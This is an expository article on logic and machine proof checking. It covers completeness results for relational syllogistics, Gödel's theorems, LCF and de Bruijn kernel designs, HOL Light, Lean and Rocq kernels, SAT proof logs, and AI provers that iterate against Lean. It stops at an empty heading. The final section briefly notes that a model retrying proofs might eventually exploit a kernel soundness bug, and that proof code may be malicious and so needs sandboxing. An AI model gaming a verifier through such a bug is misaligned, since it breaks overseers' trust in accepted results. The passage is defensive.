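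The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan made the same point with the argument that every man is an animal, so whoever kills a man kills an animal. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 had already discussed such inferences, but treated them as needing at most some clever rewording. De Morgan concluded that relations need their own logical principles.

One repair is to add a rule that lets us infer from "every p is a q" that anything that has a given relation to some p has the same relation to some q. If the relation is "is a head of", the rule covers the argument about horses. But other arguments about relations need other rules, and it is not obvious that a finite list would be enough.

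### Verbs, negated nouns and numbers

Ian Pratt-Hartmann and Lawrence Moss studied this question for six small languages in *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic*. Pratt-Hartmann added a language with numbers in *The Syllogistic with Unity*. In both papers, a rule has finitely many premises and one conclusion, all sentences of the language being studied, so indirect proof again counts separately.

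| Language | Example | Is there a finite, sound and complete set of rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical syllogistic | Every whale is a mammal | Yes, without indirect proof |
| With negated nouns | Every non-animal is a non-man | Yes, without indirect proof |
| With transitive verbs | Every baker admires some dentist | Only with indirect proof, which is needed just once, as the last step |
| With verbs and relative clauses | Everything that kills a man kills an animal | Yes, with indirect proof at any step; without it, no, unless P = NP |
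| With verbs and negated nouns | Some non-baker admires every non-dentist | No, even with indirect proof |
| With verbs, relative clauses and negated nouns | Everything that kills a non-animal kills a non-man | No, even with indirect proof |
| Classical syllogistic with "at most one" and "more than one" | At most one officer is a pilot | No, even with indirect proof |

The fourth language can express the argument about the horse's head. Its complete system has eleven rule patterns plus indirect proof, and the repair suggested above is one of the eleven.

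The need for indirect proof in the third language comes from arguments like this one:

1. Every baker admires some carpenter.
2. Every carpenter admires some dentist.
3. Every baker admires every dentist.
4. So every baker admires some dentist.

If there are no bakers, the conclusion is true on the modern reading of "every", which Pratt-Hartmann and Moss adopt. If there is a baker, there must be a carpenter, so there must be a dentist, and the baker admires that dentist.

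The argument remains valid even if the chain runs through a thousand trades. But any finite list of rules has a maximum number of premises per rule. Pratt-Hartmann and Moss take a chain with more links than that maximum, so every application of a rule leaves out at least one link. They choose the premises so that, without that link, nothing follows except sentences already among the premises, and the rules never produce anything new. Indirect proof avoids this limit by assuming that some baker admires no dentist. The proof can then start from that baker and use short rules to follow the chain one link at a time until it reaches a dentist and a contradiction.

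A complete, finite set of direct rules also limits how hard it can be to decide whether an argument is valid. A program can apply each rule in every possible way, add the results to the premises and repeat until nothing new appears. If no rule contains more than *k* different letters and the argument contains *n* nouns and verbs, each rule has at most about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> applications, so the running time grows only as a power of *n*. When arguments can contain both verbs and negated nouns, deciding validity takes exponential time in the worst case, so no finite set of direct rules can be complete.

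Indirect proof relaxes the limit. According to *The Hamiltonian Syllogistic* (2010), if a language has a finite complete system with indirect proof, then deciding whether premises in that language are consistent is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Nobody has proved that NP excludes problems that take exponential time, so Pratt-Hartmann and Moss needed a separate argument, again with long chains, to show that indirect proof doesn't help in the last two languages with verbs.

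Counting causes trouble even without verbs:

1. At most one officer is a pilot.
2. At most one officer is not a pilot.
3. At most one passenger is not an officer.
4. More than one passenger is not a Roman.
5. So at most one passenger is a Roman.

The first two premises allow at most two officers, so by the third there are at most three passengers. At least two of those passengers are not Romans, so at most one is.

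Pratt-Hartmann showed in 2009 that no finite set of rules is complete for the syllogistic with all whole numbers. The same holds for the version with only "at most one" and "more than one", which has finitely many sentence forms, so the result does not depend on the full language having infinitely many. His proof uses premises that force a long row of individuals to be identical, with a contradiction arising only when the first is identified with the last. Indirect proof does not help because, for every sentence in the vocabulary, the premises already include either that sentence or its contradictory, so refuting a temporary assumption can only return a premise the prover already had.

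Some languages about size don't have this problem. Moss found a sound and complete system for a syllogistic with the forms "there are at least as many x as y" and "there are more x than y". Jiang (2026), in *Finite Spectra of Syllogistic Logic with Cardinality Comparisons*, works out what that language can express about the size of a finite world. Its sentences can require the world to contain at least a given number of things. They can also require an even number, by stating that there are exactly as many x as non-x, but they cannot require a multiple of three.

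These negative results depend on the permitted shape of a rule. Kruckman and Moss (2018), in *Exploring the Landscape of Relational Syllogistic Logics*, study a language with "all", "some" and phrases such as "those who admire all dentists", for which no finite set of rules of this shape is complete. They restore completeness by allowing proof by cases, allowing an infinite but easily described family of rules, or extending the language. The extended language has a finite complete set of rules, although the original has none, because derivations can use sentences that the original lacks. For the most expressive language they consider, they use variables that stand for individuals.

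### Quantifiers and Gödel's completeness theorem

The German logician Gottlob Frege had built a whole logic on such variables in his *Begriffsschrift* of 1879. "Every horse is an animal" becomes "for every y, if y is a horse, then y is an animal". "For every" and "for some" are called *quantifiers*, and one can stand inside another, so "x is a head of a horse" becomes "for some y, y is a horse and x is a head of y". The term now has parts that rules can use:

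1. For every y, if y is a horse, then y is an animal. (premise)
2. *a* is a head of some horse. (assumption, where *a* can be anything)
3. *b* is a horse, and *a* is a head of *b*. (from 2, using *b* as a name for the horse)
4. *b* is an animal. (from 1 and 3)
5. *a* is a head of some animal. (from 3 and 4)
6. If *a* is a head of some horse, *a* is a head of some animal. (from 2 to 5, withdrawing the assumption)
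7. Every head of a horse is a head of an animal. (from 6, because *a* could be anything)

A checker has to enforce restrictions on the names. The name *b* must be new at line 3, since otherwise a prover could infer "*b* is grey" from "some horse is grey" and "*b* is a horse". Line 7 is correct only because no remaining premise or assumption mentions *a*.

This system is now called *first-order logic*. Its quantifiers range over individuals, not over their properties. In a common version, two rules govern "every", two govern "some", and about a dozen more cover "and", "or", "if", "not" and "equals". These rules handle all seven languages in the table. "At most one officer is a pilot" becomes "for every x and y, if both are officers and pilots, then x equals y". The long chain of trades no longer needs a long rule, because we can name a baker, then a carpenter, and so on, within a derivation.

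Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 doctoral dissertation that a small set of rules of this kind is complete for all first-order arguments. Leon Henkin's 1949 proof of the same result resembles the construction with whales and sea animals. If the premises yield no contradiction, Henkin uses names to build a world in which every premise is true.

The theorem does not provide a way to find derivations, but a program can generate all derivations in order of length and will eventually find one if the argument is valid. If it isn't, the search may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid. A program can, however, decide validity in each of the seven languages in the table. These limits on search don't affect a checker, because it receives a finished derivation.

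### The incompleteness theorems

Completeness guarantees a derivation of everything that follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms settle every question. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any consistent set of axioms (one that yields no contradiction) that a program can list and that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. For every such set, there is a sentence about whole numbers that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Gödel's version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

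The proof turns the checking of derivations into arithmetic. Gödel assigned a number to every sentence and every derivation, so that "this is a correct derivation of that sentence" became a statement about two numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when no number encodes a derivation of G. If the axioms proved G, some number would encode the derivation. A calculation from the axioms would confirm this and so refute G, making the axioms inconsistent. Consistent axioms therefore don't prove G, which means G is true, so axioms that are true of the whole numbers can't refute it either.

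The two theorems are compatible. G is true of the ordinary whole numbers, but there are other structures in which all the axioms hold and G is false. G therefore doesn't follow from the axioms, so the completeness theorem doesn't imply that G can be derived from them. Adding G as an axiom makes it provable, but the enlarged system has another true sentence that it can't prove.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem means that no proof checker with a fixed set of axioms and rules can certify every truth of arithmetic, and that failure to find a proof is not in itself evidence that a statement is false. Some of the truths that a system misses are ordinary mathematics. Goodstein's theorem of 1944 states that certain sequences of whole numbers, many of which grow enormously at first, always end at zero. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the standard Peano axioms of arithmetic cannot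 prove it, although the stronger axioms of set theory can. Gödel's theorem casts no doubt on the proofs that a checker accepts. It also gives people no advantage over machines, because a mathematician who works from a fixed list of axioms faces the same limit. To know that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, one has to know that the axioms are consistent, and a person can be wrong about that.

By the second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. A consistency proof for a proof assistant's logic therefore has to use some assumption from outside that logic, as the proofs for actual kernels do. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including the one that states its consistency. The theorem does not rule out a machine-checked proof that a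 kernel's code applies its rules correctly, since that is a claim about the program and not about whether the rules are consistent.

The limit on arithmetic also applies to logic itself when the language is expressive enough. One such language is *second-order logic*, which has quantifiers over properties as well as individuals. A few second-order axioms describe the whole numbers exactly, so a sentence of arithmetic is true if and only if it follows from them. A complete set of checkable rules for second-order logic would therefore let a program list all the truths of arithmetic, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

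More specialised logics can fail for the same reason. According to *Stalnaker's logical problem of conditionals is unsolvable* (2026), no program can list the axioms of a complete system for a certain logic of "if" sentences with quantifiers, even when the vocabulary has only three predicates. Matching mu-logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programming languages, also has no complete system of checkable rules. *Completeness and incompleteness of basic matching logic* (2026) proves incompleteness for a small part of it with only three symbols. Without the variables for individual elements, that part becomes the modal mu-calculus, which has a complete set of rules.

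### Derivations too long to write down

HOL Light, Rocq and Lean all allow quantifiers over properties and functions, although no checkable rules are complete for such languages on their standard reading. One benefit is shorter proofs. George Boolos gave an extreme example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It concerns a function *f* and a property D, and its premises hold for all positive whole numbers *n* and *x*:

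1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2.
2. *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2.
3. *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*)).
4. The number 1 has D.
5. If *x* has D, then *x* + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has D. This follows because 1 has D and D passes from each number to the next, so every number has it.

The difficulty is the size of *f*(5, 5). The first row of the function, *f*(1, *x*), is 2*x*, the second is 2<sup>*x*</sup>, and the third is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is far larger.

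The obvious first-order derivation begins with premise 4 and applies premise 5 once for each number up to *f*(5, 5). Boolos showed that even the shortest derivation in a standard first-order system has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. The completeness theorem guarantees that a derivation exists, but no one could write it down or run a checker on it.

The second-order derivation takes about a page. It defines a number as anything that has every property that 1 has and that always passes from *x* to *x* + 1. Two inductions, one inside the other, show that *f* gives a number whenever its inputs are numbers. So *f*(5, 5) is a number, and because D is one of those properties, *f*(5, 5) has D. In 2007 Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown described versions of the short proof in the proof assistants Mizar and OMEGA. Mizar works in first-order logic with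 axioms of set theory, so the short proof doesn't require quantifiers over properties. It is shorter because of the extra assumptions about which properties or sets exist.

Such assumptions can lead to contradictions. Frege's later system, published in 1893, effectively assumed that every property determines a class. In 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this assumption by considering the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Designers of proof assistants therefore want a system strong enough to allow short proofs but not so strong that it is inconsistent, and no theorem determines exactly how strong it should be.

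### Reasoning that is not deductive

Much good reasoning isn't valid in the logician's sense. Someone who sees a wet pavement in the morning may reasonably conclude that it rained overnight. If they then see a street-cleaning lorry, the conclusion loses most of its support. This cannot happen in a valid argument, because adding premises never stops the conclusion from following. A sound rule could not permit the step from "wet" to "rained", because the pavement can be wet when it hasn't rained.

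Generalising from examples raises a further problem for a checker, which compares the forms of sentences. Every emerald examined so far is green, so the next one will probably be green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose "grue" applies to things first examined before 2050 if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, so the same form of argument predicts that emeralds first examined after 2050 will be blue. Unlike the first argument, this one is absurd, but a rule based only on form must accept both or neither.

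A kernel can check part of this reasoning with probability theory, because its calculations are deductions from axioms. For example, a kernel can reject the claim that rain and no rain each have a probability of 60 percent. It can also check the arithmetic in an estimate, such as the claim that 400 crates weighing 25 kilograms each make a load of 10,000 kilograms, but it cannot check whether 25 kilograms is a fair guess for a crate.

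A medical test shows how much can depend on such inputs. Suppose the test detects 90 percent of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the test flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so a person who tests positive has about an 8 percent chance of being ill. If 100 in 1,000 have it, the test flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, and the chance is 50 percent. A kernel can certify both calculations. The initial disease rate, called the *prior*, may come from a national survey or from one clinic's records, and someone has to judge which group the patient belongs to.

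The choice of model matters as much. Suppose the prior is 10 in 1,000 and a second test also comes back positive. If the two tests make errors independently, the chance of illness rises to 45 percent. But if a harmless substance in the blood causes every false positive, and both tests react to it, a healthy person who tests positive on the first will also test positive on the second. The chance then stays at about 8 percent, assuming the second test also detects every ill person the first one detected. The kernel would accept either calculation, and only investigating the tests could settle which one applies.

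## How does a proof-checking kernel work?

Most of the code in a proof assistant is outside the kernel. It searches for proofs, simplifies formulas and displays results, and programmers change it constantly. The kernel has to ensure that no mistake in that code can turn a false statement into an accepted theorem. There are two main designs. In the first, from the computer scientist Robin Milner, the system restricts how a running program can create theorems. In the second, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, the system stores each proof in full so that a separate program can check it.

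### Milner's abstract type

Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored the proofs it built. In 1972 its computer could address little more than 1 MB of memory, shared by dozens of researchers, and the proofs soon filled it (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer erasing the earlier parts of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the later ones.

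Once the proofs are gone, something else must guarantee that every stored theorem had one. Milner used an *abstract type*, a kind of data that only a few designated functions can create. In this design, now called the LCF approach, the abstract type is "theorem" and the designated functions are the inference rules. Here is a toy kernel of this sort for part of Aristotle's syllogistic:

```
abstract type Theorem = (premises, conclusion)

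assume(A):
    return Theorem({A}, A)

celarent(t1, t2):
    if t1.conclusion is "no M is P" and t2.conclusion is "every S is M":
        return Theorem(t1.premises + t2.premises, "no S is P")
    else fail

convert_e(t):
    if t.conclusion is "no S is P":
        return Theorem(t.premises, "no P is S")
    else fail
```

A `Theorem` records that its conclusion follows from its premises. The letters S, M and P can match any nouns, but M must match the same noun in both inputs to `celarent`. Code outside the kernel can read a theorem's premises and conclusion, but the compiler rejects any such code that calls `Theorem(...)` directly.

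Camestres does not need to be in the kernel. Anyone can write it as an ordinary function that follows Aristotle's reduction:

```
camestres(t1, t2):           # every P is M; no S is M
    t3 = convert_e(t2)       # no M is S
    t4 = celarent(t3, t1)    # no P is S
    return convert_e(t4)     # no S is P
```

Given "every whale is a mammal" and "no fish is a mammal", each introduced with `assume`, the function returns a theorem with those two premises and the conclusion "no fish is a whale".

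Suppose the programmer forgets the first conversion and passes `t2` straight to `celarent`. The rule receives "no fish is a mammal" and needs a second sentence of the form "every S is a fish". It gets "every whale is a mammal" instead, so it fails and produces no theorem. If the programmer forgets the last conversion, the function returns "no whale is a fish", which follows from the premises but isn't the sentence the user wanted.

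A programmer could also make the mistake of writing a function for an invalid form, such as "every man is an animal, no horse is a man, so no horse is an animal". The kernel's rules yield only one new sentence from those two premises, "no man is a horse". The function could call `assume` on the desired conclusion, but then it would return the theorem that no horse is an animal *if no horse is an animal*. This theorem is correct but useless, and the assumption appears in its list of premises. Users therefore have to read the premises as well as the conclusion.

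The list of premises also solves the problem of temporary assumptions in indirect proof:

```
indirect(t1, t2, A):
    if t1.conclusion and t2.conclusion are contradictories:
        return Theorem(t1.premises + t2.premises - {A}, contradictory of A)
    else fail
```

If a program stops the proof of Baroco too early, at "every sea animal is a mammal", it gets a theorem that still lists the temporary assumption as a premise. Only `indirect` can remove that assumption, and the resulting theorem has the assumption's contradictory as its conclusion. Two more functions, one for Barbara and one for the conversion of "every S is P", would give the toy kernel all five of Smiley's rules. Any valid argument in the syllogistic could then be derived by some program.

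### De Bruijn's stored proofs

The proof of Camestres can also be written down as a piece of data:

```
ConvertE(Celarent(ConvertE(Premise 2), Premise 1))
```

`Celarent` is only a label, and anyone can write it anywhere. A checker works outward from the innermost part of the proof, finding the sentence each part proves. It then compares the final sentence with the one the proof is supposed to establish. If someone leaves out the inner `ConvertE`, the checker stops at `Celarent`, because the two sentences do not fit the rule.

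The person who checks a proof can use a different program, and even a different computer, from the one that produced it. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program can check its proofs independently. Paulson points out that someone who completely distrusts a proof can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic.

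A checker for a simple logic can be very short. The one in Peano Lab, a teaching system for arithmetic, has 234 lines of Python, according to Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*. Python lets programmers define objects that count as equal to anything. Someone could use such an object in a false proof to match any formula, so the checker accepts only the exact kinds of object that its own code defines.

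Milner's design depends even more on the programming language, because the kernel runs in the same program as the code it guards against. If that code can get around the abstract type, it can create theorems without applying the inference rules. Both designs also fail if the kernel contains a wrong rule.

### HOL Light

John Harrison's HOL Light follows Milner's design. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which quantifiers can range over properties and functions. Harrison, in *HOL Light*, builds almost everything from one logical symbol, the equals sign. Between two statements, "p = q" means that both are true or both are false. There are ten primitive rules:

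| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| `REFL` | nothing | t = t |
| `TRANS` | s = t and t = u | s = u |
| `MK_COMB` | f = g and a = b | f(a) = g(b) |
| `ABS` | s = t | The function taking *x* to s equals the function taking *x* to t |
| `BETA` | nothing | The function taking *x* to t, applied to *x*, equals t |
| `ASSUME` | nothing | p, with p as an assumption |
| `EQ_MP` | p = q and p | q |
| `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE` | p, possibly assuming q, and q, possibly assuming p | p = q, without those two assumptions |
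| `INST` | A theorem with variables | The same theorem with terms in their place |
| `INST_TYPE` | A theorem with type variables | The same theorem with types in their place |

`ASSUME` is the same rule as the toy kernel's `assume`. `ABS` requires that *x* not occur free in any assumption, a restriction much like the one on the name *a* in the derivation about horses' heads.

The familiar logical words come from definitions. "If p then q" means that "p and q" equals p. "For every x, P(x)" means that P equals the function that returns "true" for every input. The usual rules for "if" and "every" are therefore programs outside the kernel, like `camestres`.

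Even one of the ten rules is there only for convenience. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, points out that the others can replace `TRANS`. The trick is to treat "s equals" as a function, which takes a term and returns a statement:

1. s = t. (premise)
2. t = u. (premise)
3. The function "s equals" is equal to itself. (by `REFL`)
4. The statement "s = t" equals the statement "s = u". (from 3 and 2, by `MK_COMB`)
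5. s = u. (from 4 and 1, by `EQ_MP`)

HOL Light adds three axioms. *Extensionality* says that the function taking *x* to t(*x*) is t itself. *Choice* provides an operator that, for any property, picks out something with that property if anything has it. *Infinity* says that there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison notes that the logic becomes classical only through the axiom of choice, so an intuitionist who objects to "P or not P" can reject that axiom. Two other principles let users define new constants and types, under conditions that prevent a definition from introducing a contradiction.

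These rules are too small for daily work. One of Harrison's derived rules, `REAL_ARITH`, can prove, for example, that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. Its code is several dozen pages long, but users don't have to trust any of it. A bug would normally make the rule fail, and Harrison says in a footnote that the rule might also return a true theorem other than the one requested. The faulty versions of `camestres` had the same two outcomes.

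The kernel is one file of source code, *fusion.ml* (2012). Its interface lists the functions that return a theorem and those that read a theorem's assumptions and conclusion. Another function lists the axioms, so a user can see whether anybody has added one.

### Proofs as terms in Lean and Rocq

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) store proofs, treating a statement as a type and a proof of it as a *term*, or expression, of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every x, B(x)" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of B(x). Checking a proof is then the same as checking that a program never passes a function the wrong kind of input.

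Take the argument about toasters and time machines. In Lean's notation, ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "if … then", and the colon means "has the type". The two premises are:

```
h1 : ∀ x, Toaster x → Gold x
h2 : ∀ x, Gold x → TimeMachine x
```

The statement to prove is `∀ x, Toaster x → TimeMachine x`, and this term proves it:

```
fun (x : Thing) (t : Toaster x) => h2 x (h1 x t)
```

The term is a function with two inputs, an object `x` and a proof `t` that `x` is a toaster. The kernel works out its type as follows:

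1. `h1 x` has type `Toaster x → Gold x`, because `h1` applies to any object.
2. `h1 x t` has type `Gold x`, because `t` is the kind of proof that `h1 x` takes.
3. `h2 x` has type `Gold x → TimeMachine x`.
4. `h2 x (h1 x t)` has type `TimeMachine x`.
5. The whole function has type `∀ x, Toaster x → TimeMachine x`.

This type is the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the prover had written `h2 x t`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `h2 x` takes a proof that `x` is gold and `t` proves only that `x` is a toaster.

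Steps 1 to 4 use the rule for applying a function, and step 5 uses the rule for forming one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out both rules and a third that makes checking harder. Under the third rule, a proof of one statement also counts as a proof of any statement that the kernel can turn into it by computing. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" has a one-word proof, `rfl`, which shows that something equals itself. To accept this proof, the kernel has to compute that 2 + 2 is 4.

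Lean defines whole numbers by starting at zero and adding one repeatedly, so 1,000,000 written out this way is an expression with a million steps. To avoid such long expressions, Lean's kernel also does ordinary computer arithmetic on large numbers. This makes calculations fast, but it adds the arithmetic code to the trusted base.

The kernel also checks declarations of new data types. When a user defines the whole numbers by declaring zero and "add one", the kernel supplies the rule for induction. It must reject some declarations. For example, if each member of a type T could contain a function that takes members of T as input, a prover could derive a contradiction much like Russell's paradox. If a list can contain further lists of the same type, the kernel rewrites the declaration in a simpler form, checks that form and translates it back, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains.

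Recursive functions, which call themselves, pose another danger. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) gives the example of a Rocq function, `loop`, that is supposed to return something of any type the user names. It defines `loop n` as `loop n`, so it never returns anything, but its type would make it a proof of every statement. Rocq's kernel therefore has to check that recursive functions finish. In Lean, code outside the kernel translates them into uses of the induction rule.

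People usually build proof terms with *tactics*, programs that construct the term from short commands such as "use induction", rather than by hand. If a faulty tactic produces a term, the kernel rejects it unless it is a valid proof of some statement.

Declaring an axiom still lets a prover introduce an unproved assumption, as `assume` did in the toy kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to print the axioms behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard. One makes statements that imply each other equal, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third concerns treating related objects as equal. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap.

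### How big is a kernel?

Estimates of the size of Lean's kernel vary. One online exchange (Henson and Böving, 2024) gives "a couple of thousand lines". In another, *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025), van Doorn tentatively guesses 20,000. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) gives a two-part count for Rocq.

| Program | Lines of code | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
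| Lean's own kernel | About 2,000 | August 2024 | C++ code, with no boundary stated |
| Lean's own kernel | About 20,000 | February 2025 | A guess, with no sharp line between the kernel and the code around it |
| Lean's own kernel | About 8,000 | 2026 | The main kernel, as counted by Freer and Subramanian |
| Other checkers for Lean | 6,000 to 8,000 | February 2025 | The checker and the code that displays statements |
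| Rocq's kernel | About 30,000 | 2021 | 20,000 lines of OCaml, and 10,000 of C for fast computation |
| Peano Lab's checker | 234 | 2026 | The checker alone, for a much simpler logic |

Much of the disagreement is about which code counts as part of the kernel. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* describes the core file of a Lean checker written in Rust as over 1,000 lines long, or over 5,000 with the files it imports. The larger number is more useful to an auditor because an error in an imported file can do just as much harm. None of these counts includes the compiler. The Rocq figure also leaves out a mode for fast calculation that relies on the whole OCaml compiler.

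In a *response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, Wiedijk (2014) wrote that only the HOL family has really small kernels, and that Rocq's was very interesting but "not small". Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's, and by these counts they got one, but it is still a lot to read.

### What belongs in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean and Rocq put far too much in their kernels. He wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) after a kernel bug, rumoured to involve nested data types, let Lean accept a false proof. He would start from a few axioms and rules and derive everything else, including data types and recursive functions, even though postulating them is easier.

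HOL Light, for example, derives the whole numbers from the axiom of infinity, using a definition like the one in Boolos's short proof. That definition makes induction a theorem, so the kernel needs no trusted code to generate it. Other data types take more work, and recursive functions are especially tedious because somebody has to prove that a function satisfying the definition exists. Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks, but it only has to be done once. A program outside the kernel can then repeat the construction for each new definition, and if that program has a bug, the definition fails.

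Paulson's other complaint is that some systems store proofs, which takes a lot of memory and which Milner showed to be unnecessary half a century ago. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. He suspects the two problems are linked, since the systems that store proofs are also the ones with crowded kernels, but he isn't sure why.

Part of the reason may be that stored proofs need to be short. If the kernel can compute, a long calculation takes one word in the proof; otherwise, the proof has to record every step. An LCF system can carry out the same steps and discard them.

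In *The State of Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) presents the stored proof as an advantage because people can export it and check it independently. He also lists a minimal kernel and easy-to-write independent checkers among Lean's design principles. He and Paulson agree that kernels should be small, but they disagree about whether other people should also be able to repeat the check with their own programs.

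Stored proofs are large but now manageable. The export of Mathlib takes up 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines, according to *Test "mathlib"* from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers. In late November 2026 the arena had 36 entries, some of them versions of the same program, and 25 checked all of Mathlib. Lean's own kernel needed 33.7 minutes of processor time and 9.9 GB of memory. Nanoda, the checker that Sutherland ran on the Riemann proof, needed 16 minutes, and the fastest entry took 63 seconds and 5 GB. Another used only 2.7 GB. The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each program executes, so they don't depend on the computer's speed.

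A second check of the whole library takes a minute, so checking time is a weak argument against storing proofs. Storing them still takes up memory while people are developing proofs. *Debugging help* (Makarius, 2020) quotes a message in which Mario Carneiro describes adding a record of proofs to Isabelle, which normally discards them. Creating the record took very little computation, but it kept old data in use, so the computer could free less memory.

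Optimising kernels for speed also makes them harder to read. Joachim Breitner wrote what he called a naive kernel for Lean (Bailey and Breitner, 2026), but it doesn't finish checking Mathlib in the arena. Carneiro kept all the official kernel's optimisations in his own checker, lean4lean. He says it is hard to tell which ones are critical, because an optimisation may matter only for certain kinds of proof (Breitner and Carneiro, 2023). An auditor has to study the optimisations as well as the logic. But a faster checker needn't be more elaborate. Chris Bailey, who created the faster checker Nanoda, attributes its speed partly to simpler data structures, which are possible because the program has only one job.

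HOL Light's rules are much easier to audit, since all ten fit in a short table. But the auditor must also trust that OCaml protects the abstract type. Harrison writes that HOL Light proof scripts are ultimately OCaml programs, so rechecking someone else's proof means running their program alongside the kernel. That is reasonable among colleagues but risky if the person who wrote the proof might be trying to cheat.

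Building a Lean proof can run code supplied with it. For proofs that may be malicious, the Lean Language Reference recommends building the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, then exporting it to a file and checking that file outside the sandbox with several kernels. The kernels read the proof as data and never run the code that produced it. This is a strong reason to store proofs so they can be checked separately when the author is unknown or when nobody has reviewed the code, as with much AI-written work.

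A kernel can keep to Paulson's short list of primitives, without built-in data types or recursion, and still produce a stored proof that de Moura could recheck. Hurd describes a system called OpenTheory that uses essentially HOL Light's rules and writes its proofs to a log. Another of his kernels, in Hurd (2004), *Structure mlibKernel*, has an abstract type in which each theorem also records the rule and the earlier theorems it came from. The logs of such a system would be longer than Lean's for the same calculation, and its users would have to construct data types and recursion from the primitives. Lean and Rocq cannot easily move to this design because their libraries depend on the rules they already have.

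Neither design requires the original proof script to make sense to a human reader. Paulson wants scripts that mathematicians can follow, with the intermediate claims written out, because some readers will not be reassured by any program. A readable script can also expose a bad definition, because the steps won't go as a mathematician would expect.

### Proof logs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers use stored proofs too. A SAT solver takes a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" and looks for true or false values for its variables that make it true. If it finds them, anybody can check them by substitution. If there are none, the solver can write a log of inferences that ends in a contradiction. A typical step goes from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes a checker for such logs with a correctness proof in Rocq. The checker's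 main definitions took about 160 lines and the proof nearly 4,000, and the checker could handle logs with more than a million inferences. Rocq translated the definitions into about 2,450 lines of OCaml, and the developers added 324 more by hand. Lean's tactic `bv_decide` works in a similar way on problems about computer arithmetic. It runs its log checker as compiled code, which is faster than running it inside the kernel but requires users to trust Lean's compiler as well. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each such calculation as a separate axiom, which appears when a user prints the axioms behind the theorem.

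## What is established when a kernel accepts a proof written by an AI?

When a kernel accepts a proof, anyone who trusts the axioms and the rest of the trusted base can believe the formal statement, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But the formal statement can differ from the theorem in the accompanying paper, and the accepted proof can differ from the paper's argument. Both problems became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to produce hundreds of accepted proofs, some of them millions of lines long.

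### How a model and a kernel work together

The user starts with a formal statement. A model writes a candidate proof, and Lean checks it. If the check fails, Lean returns an error message and the model tries again. For example, if the model left out the step from "toaster" to "gold object" in the proof about time machines, the message would show which step was missing. This repeats until the kernel accepts a proof or the user's budget runs out.

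Some systems also use the verdicts to plan. Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, splits a theorem into smaller ones, tries to prove each, and changes its plan according to which attempts succeed. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes its use on cryptographic software. One function calculates how far to shrink a problem in each round of a test. Engineers had stated in Lean that its result never exceeds a set maximum and never overshoots the final target, but they had left both proofs blank until Aleph supplied them in February 2026. The first proof relies on a lemma Aleph added: if a program returns *a* when *a* is less than *b*, and returns *b* otherwise, the result is at most *b*. Aleph also found that this proof didn't need one of the engineers' assumptions.

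Developers can use the same verdicts to train a model without having anyone mark its attempts by hand. They let the model try to prove many statements, then adjust its weights to make proofs like the accepted ones more likely.

Because the model is outside the trusted base, it need not reason well or honestly for an accepted proof to be reliable. A proof that a correct kernel accepts after a million failed attempts is also as reliable as one it accepts on the first. A human examiner who wrongly passes one bad proof in a hundred would pass about 10,000 out of a million bad proofs, but a correct kernel would pass none. Repeated attempts are a risk only if the kernel has a soundness bug, which a model that keeps trying may eventually hit.

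The engineers still had to decide what to prove. Klaus and colleagues reported in May 2026 that people were choosing the specifications and the mathematical definitions behind them. The researchers expected this division of labour to shift as provers improved.

### One attempt without feedback

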